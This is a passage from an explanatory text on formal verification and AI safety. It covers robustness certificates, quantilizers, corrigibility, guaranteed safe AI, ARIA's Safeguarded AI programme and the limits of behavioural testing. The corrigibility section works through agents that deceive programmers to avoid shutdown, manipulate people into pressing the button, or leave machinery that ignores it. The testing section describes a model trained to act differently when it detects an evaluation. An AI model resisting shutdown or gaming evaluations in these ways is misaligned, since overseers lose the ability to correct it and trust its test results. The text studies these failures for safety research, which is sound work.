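Here distance means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

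The proof finds the worst possible f. Suppose an attacker moves the picture by a distance d. Of all the classifiers that give the top answer with probability p on the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the move. Its share of votes for the original answer falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

In the example, the share falls from 99 per cent to about 91 per cent at d = 0.5, 63 per cent at d = 1 and 50 per cent at d = 1.16. Any other classifier keeps at least as many votes, so the formula holds for every f. No formula that uses only p can guarantee a larger radius, because the worst-case classifier changes its answer just beyond this one.

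The idea came from differential privacy. Lecuyer and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), treated the pixels of a picture like the records in a dataset. If a noisy classifier is (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to changes of a certain size, such a change can lower the probability p of the top answer to no less than e^(−ε)(p − δ). It can raise the probability q of another answer to no more than e^ε q + δ. The top answer therefore stays on top if

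p > e^(2ε) q + (1 + e^ε)δ.

With ε = 1, δ = 0, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.74, which is less than p, so the answer is safe. Differential privacy here protects a prediction from changes to the picture but does not protect the privacy of the training data. The later analysis by Cohen and colleagues does not use differential privacy and certifies a much larger radius for the same noise.

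Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer.
2. Run f on 100,000 new copies and count how many get that answer.
3. Calculate a lower limit for p that has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being too high.
4. If the limit is above 1/2, report the answer and the radius. Otherwise, report no result.

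If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit is about 0.99. Even if all of them do, the limit is only about 0.99993, which caps the certified radius at about 1.9 for σ = 0.5.

The certificate is therefore statistical, and among 10,000 certificates, about 10 could be wrong. Sampling still achieves more here than in a privacy audit, because the smoothing theorem covers every f, including one that behaves strangely on rare inputs. The tester therefore has to estimate only the probability of one common event.

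The certificate also covers only g. The original network f may still change its answer after a change of one brightness step, so a company that certifies g and then runs f to save time has no guarantee for its product. Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds. Classifying one with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but in one test g then gave no answer for 12 per cent of the photographs. An attacker may be able to make this happen much more often.

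Smoothing works with networks of any size, but the noise makes pictures harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues achieved 49 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, with 67 per cent ordinary accuracy. At a radius of 1.0, certified accuracy was 37 per cent and ordinary accuracy was 57 per cent.

### Certificates for language models

Verifiers have so far certified language systems far smaller than the ones people use. VNN-COMP's language tasks, called safeNLP, involve two classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and the other to recognise medical queries. Each task starts with variants of a sentence, produced by adding typing errors, changing words and rephrasing. An existing language model turns each variant into a list of numbers, which is then reduced to 30 numbers. The verifier must prove that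 the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains all the reduced lists.

Such a proof covers the small classifier but not the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers. A paraphrase that the designers did not generate may fall outside the box. The box also contains many points that correspond to no sentence, so a violation may be one that no user could cause.

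Large language models are transformers, which are especially hard to verify because they multiply computed values together. VNN-COMP includes two image transformers with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, which their designers kept small for this reason. VaultGemma, a small language model by current standards, has about 13,000 times as many parameters as the larger of the two. Proofs that bound a transformer's accuracy have also dealt with very small models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the main formal methods still apply only to small networks, although it expects researchers to eventually verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

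Text also lacks a natural measure of distance. Adding the single word "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may change every word. Counting changed tokens gives an exact definition, but the number of cases to check grows quickly. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, about 5 million other prompts differ in one token and 12 trillion differ in two. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* describes a complete formal definition of robustness for text as an open problem.

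Some researchers therefore certify the probability that a model produces a bad output instead. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes formal bounds on the probability of harmful outputs, and *BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier for language models that does not rely on random sampling.

Bounds of this kind are possible because a language model assigns an exact probability to each next token. For one fixed prompt, a program can explore the possible answers as a branching tree and add up their probabilities. Suppose answers with a total probability of 90 per cent obey a rule, answers with a total of 2 per cent break it, and the remaining 8 per cent is unexplored. The model then breaks the rule with a probability between 2 and 10 per cent. This method works for a model of any size that the program can run, but the result applies only to that prompt, and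 an attacker would choose a different one. A program must also be able to check the rule, so a rule against "harmful" answers first needs a definition of "harmful" that a program can apply.

Conversations add more cases to check, because each answer depends on everything that came before. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses this problem. If the chance of a harmful answer were at most 1 per cent at every turn, whatever the user had written earlier, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten turns would be at most 10 per cent. It is difficult to prove the 1 per cent bound for every possible conversation history.

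### Whether small distances matter

Critics of robustness certificates object that the errors people care about rarely come from tiny changes to an input. The pixels in a picture of a pedestrian in fog or an unusual coat may differ greatly from those in any test picture. In the ImageNet experiments, a radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values, each changes by less than one step. Turning the camera slightly would change many pixels by more than that. Each certificate also applies only around a picture someone has checked, and the new pictures a car's camera takes on the road have not been checked.

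One reply is that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement. An attacker who can alter the data reaching a network will look for changes that people cannot see, and a certificate rules out successful attacks of this kind within its radius, whatever method the attacker uses. This is a good answer for deliberate attacks, but it does not address natural changes such as fog.

Other researchers keep the formula and change what counts as close. One set of VNN-COMP tasks joins a classifier to a second network that produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit. The verifier checks a range of settings for the second network instead of a range of pixel values, so two pictures can be close even if most of their pixels differ. But the certificate covers only the pictures that the second network can produce, and anyone relying on it must also trust that network. Another set, MetaRoom, is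 about certifying object recognition when a robot's camera moves. The types of movement are realistic, but the movements can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

The objection is much weaker when a network has only a few inputs and each has a physical meaning. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds, and engineers can say directly which advice would be dangerous. VNN-COMP also includes 12 networks meant to guarantee the safety of simple control systems with two to six state variables. The property must hold for every state within the stated limits, not just near chosen examples. Verifiers proved the property for six of the networks and found violations in the other six.

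## Formal safety definitions for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions, such as placing orders or moving a robot. Whether an action is safe usually depends on what happens afterwards in the world outside the program. Researchers have still proposed formal definitions of safety for agents, some with short proofs.

### Quantilizers

In a common mathematical model, an agent scores every possible action and takes the one with the highest expected score. This is dangerous if the score leaves out something people care about. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. The announcement introduces Jessica Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, which chooses a good action but not always the best one.

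A quantilizer takes a fraction q and a reference distribution γ, which gives the probability of each action under some familiar behaviour, such as a human trader's. It ranks the actions by expected score and keeps the top actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability under γ. Then it picks one of these at random, with probability proportional to γ. If a trader is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans and q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random from the ten highest-scoring plans.

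Each plan it keeps had a probability of 1/1,000 and now has a probability of 1/10, which is 100 times as high. In general, the quantilizer takes an action a with probability p(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ p(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)c(a).

With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the reference behaviour. The designers don't have to know what the harm is or include it in the score.

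They do have to know how costly the reference behaviour is to get a figure from the bound. Suppose a crash would cost £100 billion. If one human plan in 10 million causes a crash, the expected cost is £10,000 per plan, and the quantilizer's is at most £1 million. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the quantilizer's bound is £1 billion. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million, someone would have to observe about 30 million plans without a crash. Those plans must also come from the distribution the program samples, because a program that imitates traders imperfectly may sometimes propose plans that no trader would consider.

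The worst case is plausible, because a plan that manipulates the market may score well for the same reason that it is harmful. If all the harmful plans are in the top 1 per cent, the expected harm is 100 times as high as under the reference behaviour. A larger q gives a stronger guarantee but a less effective agent, and at q = 1 the agent copies the reference behaviour.

The inequality p(a) ≤ 100γ(a) has the same form as one direction of pure differential privacy, with ε = ln 100, or about 4.6. The ε values also add up over successive steps, as they do in differential privacy. If an agent quantilizes each step separately and a disaster takes three particular steps in a row, the disaster can become a million (100³) times as likely. Choosing a whole plan at once keeps the factor at 100, but then designers need to know the risks of whole plans.

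### Corrigibility

Another approach requires that people can always stop the agent. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. An agent that maximises a score normally has a reason to resist, because it can usually score more by continuing to run.

They study a small model in which the agent acts once, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a normal score U_N, which may contain mistakes, and a score U_S that rewards shutting down. They want to combine them into a score U that meets five requirements:

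1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to cause the button to be pressed.
4. Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

A fixed reward for shutting down when the programmers press a button can give an agent an incentive to influence whether they press it. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 points and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can also deceive them, which lowers that chance to 10 per cent but reduces the value of normal operation to 9 points. If shutting down earns nothing, honesty is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 points and deception is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If shutting down earns 100 points, the agent may do something alarming so that the programmers press the button.

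Soares and colleagues therefore examine a technique called utility indifference, based on work by Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives U_N. If someone does, it receives U_S + f(a), where a is its first action and

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The correction f makes the two cases equally valuable on average, whatever the agent does first. In the example, honesty is now worth 10 points and deception 9. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and it will not give up any of its normal score to change the chance of a press.

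But it will not give up any of that score to keep its machines under control either. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery, and making the machines obey the shutdown button would lower U_N by 0.01 points. If the machines ignore the button, U_S falls by 1,000 points, but f rises by 1,000 to compensate. The agent therefore keeps the 0.01 points by letting the machines ignore the button, which violates the fourth requirement.

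The formula also fails the second and third requirements in some situations. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so the toss is worth 5 points on average. The agent could build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] would be 10. Because f would make the outcome with a press worth 10 as well, the agent builds the arm. If an existing arm pressed the button after heads, the agent would have an incentive to remove it.

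Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin problem. They consider the machinery problem harder, because an agent cannot act exactly like a normal U_N maximiser and also spend effort on preserving the shutdown button. They do not say how much effort would be right. An agent told to preserve the button at any cost might spend all its resources checking that the button still works.

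These results are easy to check because the agent's score, options and beliefs are explicit in the model. A real agent built from a trained neural network has no explicit formula for these that testers can inspect. Testers can at least try to refute an ordinary safety property such as "the motors stop within one second of a press". "The agent has no incentive to prevent a press" is harder to test because it also concerns options the agent has never had. Even "shutdown" is hard to define. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby.

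*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. An AI that gained access to its off-button would press it, so a dangerous escape would end in a shutdown. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent would manipulate people into turning it off, for example by threatening harm. Goldstein argues this problem is not so serious.

### Never making a false claim

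Formal definitions of desirable properties can also conflict. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, and as trusted if people assume it is safe. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as always matching or exceeding human ability, and argues that no system can have all three properties.

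A program like the one in the halting-problem proof shows how such a conflict can arise. The program asks the AI whether the program itself will ever halt. It halts if the AI answers "never" and otherwise runs forever. Either answer would be false, so a safe AI must not answer. A person who trusts the AI to be safe can therefore conclude that the program runs forever, which answers a question that the AI cannot.

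The conflict depends on the word "always". An AI that outperformed people on every practical task but had to decline this question would not count as AGI under the definition, so the result hardly limits what a safe system could be used for.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a general framework for proving that an AI's effects on the world are acceptable. It has three parts:

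- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The certificate can be a proof that a bad event never happens or an upper limit on its probability. The framework also allows weaker guarantees, such as an estimate that approaches a correct upper limit as computation increases. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and make conservative predictions where it is uncertain.

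In a simple case, an AI decides when to heat a tank of water, and the specification is that the water never exceeds 50°C. In the world model, the water warms by at most 2 degrees a minute when the heater is on and does not warm when the heater is off, and the thermometer is accurate to within half a degree. Once a minute, a small program called a gatekeeper reads the thermometer and lets the AI turn the heater on for the next minute only if the reading is 47 or lower.

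The invariant is that the water temperature is at most 50 degrees. If the heater is on, the water was at most 47.5 degrees at the last reading and can reach at most 49.5 before the next. If the heater is off, the water gets no warmer. Water that starts below 50 degrees therefore never exceeds 50. The proof uses no facts about the AI, so the AI could be a huge neural network that nobody understands.

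It depends on the world model. If someone drains two-thirds of the tank, the same heater could warm the remaining water by 6 degrees a minute, and water at 47.5 degrees could reach 53.5 before the gatekeeper's next reading.

Preventing harm to people is a much more open-ended requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that never takes an action that may plausibly cause harm to a person. They acknowledge that "harm" and "cause" are hard to formalise, although philosophers and computer scientists have proposed definitions.

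Suppose a care robot can bring a patient a painkiller that causes a severe reaction once in 10,000 doses. A rule against any action that might cause harm forbids every dose. A rule that limits the risk of a severe reaction to one in 1,000 per dose allows them all. But if the risk of each dose is independent, a patient who takes three doses a day for a year has about a 10 per cent chance of a severe reaction. The specification therefore also needs a limit on the total risk over the whole period.

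A formal definition of harm needs a baseline. If a robot that dispenses painkillers harms a patient only when it makes her worse off than doing nothing would, then leaving her in agony never counts as harm. If leaving her in pain does count, someone has to decide how much pain justifies what risk. The robot's world model must also predict how her body will respond to the tablets, what else she has taken, and whether she will give them to someone else. Defining harm and building this model may be harder than writing a safety proof.

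### Whether the world model can be good enough

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody can obtain strong proofs about the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance, but they proved only that the software had no design errors, not that the rover would land safely.

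Dickson also considers machines that make DNA to order. To prove that such a machine will never produce a dangerous virus, a verifier would need a model of how any new virus affects the human body. The human body has about 36 trillion cells, and one of the most advanced cell simulations by 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell.

A perfect model would also need data about the starting state. In 2024, researchers published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, which took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of an entire brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

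Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model only has to be a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows everything that could really happen and perhaps more. A model that says only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. A world model also doesn't need complete data about the starting state. The water heater's proof, for example, uses a limit on the starting temperature, not the position of every molecule.

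Ammann adds that engineers can often model a system without its finest details. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most human players. The robot's success is evidence that simple models can be useful, but not that they can support a guarantee, because the simulation had no proven limit on its error.

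In case the model is wrong, Ammann recommends a monitor that compares predictions with observations and switches to a cautious backup system if they disagree. In the water heater example, this works if someone drains the tank at 30 degrees, because the monitor detects that the water is warming too fast while it is still well below the limit, but at 47 degrees it is too late. A monitor therefore helps only if the system can still recover after the first mismatch.

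Dickson also says the framework's supporters believe they can guarantee a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, replied that the specification can include probabilities and that the approach does not depend on a zero failure rate. The reply fairly corrects Dickson's account of the 2024 paper. But a limit of one failure in a million is also a claim about the physical world, and it is only as reliable as the model it is based on.

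The reply about overapproximation is convincing for the tank, where a loose limit still leaves the AI plenty to do, but less so for people. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. In one sound model, any sentence might persuade anyone to do anything, but a verifier using it would have to reject every sentence the AI proposed. A narrower model would let the AI speak, but nobody knows how to show that it includes every real possibility. DNA poses a similar problem because a small change in a sequence can make a harmless virus dangerous.

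In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the biology would take about a thousand years of progress. He broadly favours using AI to write formally verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

Ammann answers that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit. She also expects AI to help build better models. This second claim is more speculative, because a proof assistant can reject a bad AI-written proof, but no program can do the same for a bad model of human behaviour.

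### The Safeguarded AI programme

The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

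The programme has since changed direction. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled a plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities.

Ammann later replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that ARIA moved £18 million from the cancelled work into tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs. She also writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

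ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the agency is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, but existing projects will run to completion. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice advertises a further £2.5–3.5 million per team, with a deadline of 31 October 2026.

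The change takes the programme towards problems where formal methods already have a good record. A specification for a firewall can be precise, and most of what is relevant to it happens inside a computer. But we will learn little from verified firewalls about whether anyone can specify harm to a patient. Ammann still hopes to reach physical systems later, and she acknowledges that buyers need some way to know that a proof describes the system they received.

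### Whether tests can reveal an agent's norms

Most developers evaluate AI systems by testing how they behave. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that such tests cannot settle which norms a system follows. He represents a system's norms by a rule θ that determines how it acts in every possible situation. His theorem has three premises:

1. The evaluator sees the system's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
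2. The system can respond to clues that are more common in tests than in ordinary use.
3. There are two rules, θ and θ′, that produce the same behaviour throughout the test but different behaviour elsewhere.

No test confined to those situations can therefore distinguish θ from θ′. Each possible test result has the same probability under both rules, so any method of judging the results must treat the two rules alike, however many times the test is repeated.

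Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half the layouts in ordinary use. An agent that always takes the safe path passes every test, but so does one that takes it only when there are plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a dangerous shortcut.

The theorem follows almost entirely from the third premise, which already states that the two rules match throughout the test. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can find failures and measure how well a system follows rules in the tested situations, and he does not present the theorem as a universal impossibility result. An evaluator who had good reason to exclude θ′, for example from knowing how the developers built the system, could still draw a conclusion.

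He also proves a more practical result. Let I be the amount of information, in natural units, that the clues give the system about whether it is in a test, assuming that tests and ordinary use are equally likely. The probability of any kind of action can then differ between the two by at most

√(2I).

If guardrails are the only clue, I is about 0.216 and the limit is about 66 percentage points. The true maximum is 50 points, because half of the ordinary layouts look just like the tests. If the tests also left out the guardrails half the time, I would be 0 and the agent could not behave differently in tests. This gives evaluators a good reason to make tests resemble ordinary use, though they could still miss a disaster that is rare in both.

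To show that the problem can occur in a language model, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to comply when a prompt clearly indicated an evaluation and to behave differently when the same purpose was only implied. Because he deliberately trained the model to behave this way, the experiment does not show how often the problem arises by accident. He concludes that evaluators need other evidence, such as information about what happens inside a model.

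### Compact proofs

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, show one way to turn such information into a guarantee. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithm a trained network has learned. The researchers trained very small transformers, with one layer and a single attention head, to report the largest of several numbers, then tried to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy.

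With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A brute-force proof runs the network on all of them and gives its exact accuracy. With ten numbers there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs, so brute force quickly becomes impractical as the inputs get longer.

A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the network works. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and the rest of the network copies the number with the most weight to the output. The proof groups inputs with the same largest number and calculates the least favourable case in each group, instead of checking every input. If the network gets that case right, it gets the whole group right. Some of these proofs need a number of steps that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which is only 262,144 for a vocabulary of 64.

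Shorter proofs usually guarantee a lower accuracy, because a whole group of cases counts as a failure if the worst one might fail. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks and found that, among proofs of the same length, those based on a more faithful explanation of the network gave tighter bounds.

The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is unexplained noise, which becomes a bigger problem with every layer. Suppose 100 errors of up to 0.01 each affect the output. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1 or less. Without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof has to allow for a total error of 1, which may be enough to change the answer.

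Later work has applied the method to other kinds of network but not yet to large ones. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu et al., 2024) studies networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects, of which there are 120, giving 14,400 pairs. Its proofs ran about three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. Earlier explanations of the same networks were too incomplete to give a useful bound on accuracy.

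A correct answer is easy to define for these networks, but a compact proof that a care robot never harms its patient would need a specification of harm as well as an explanation of the robot's network.
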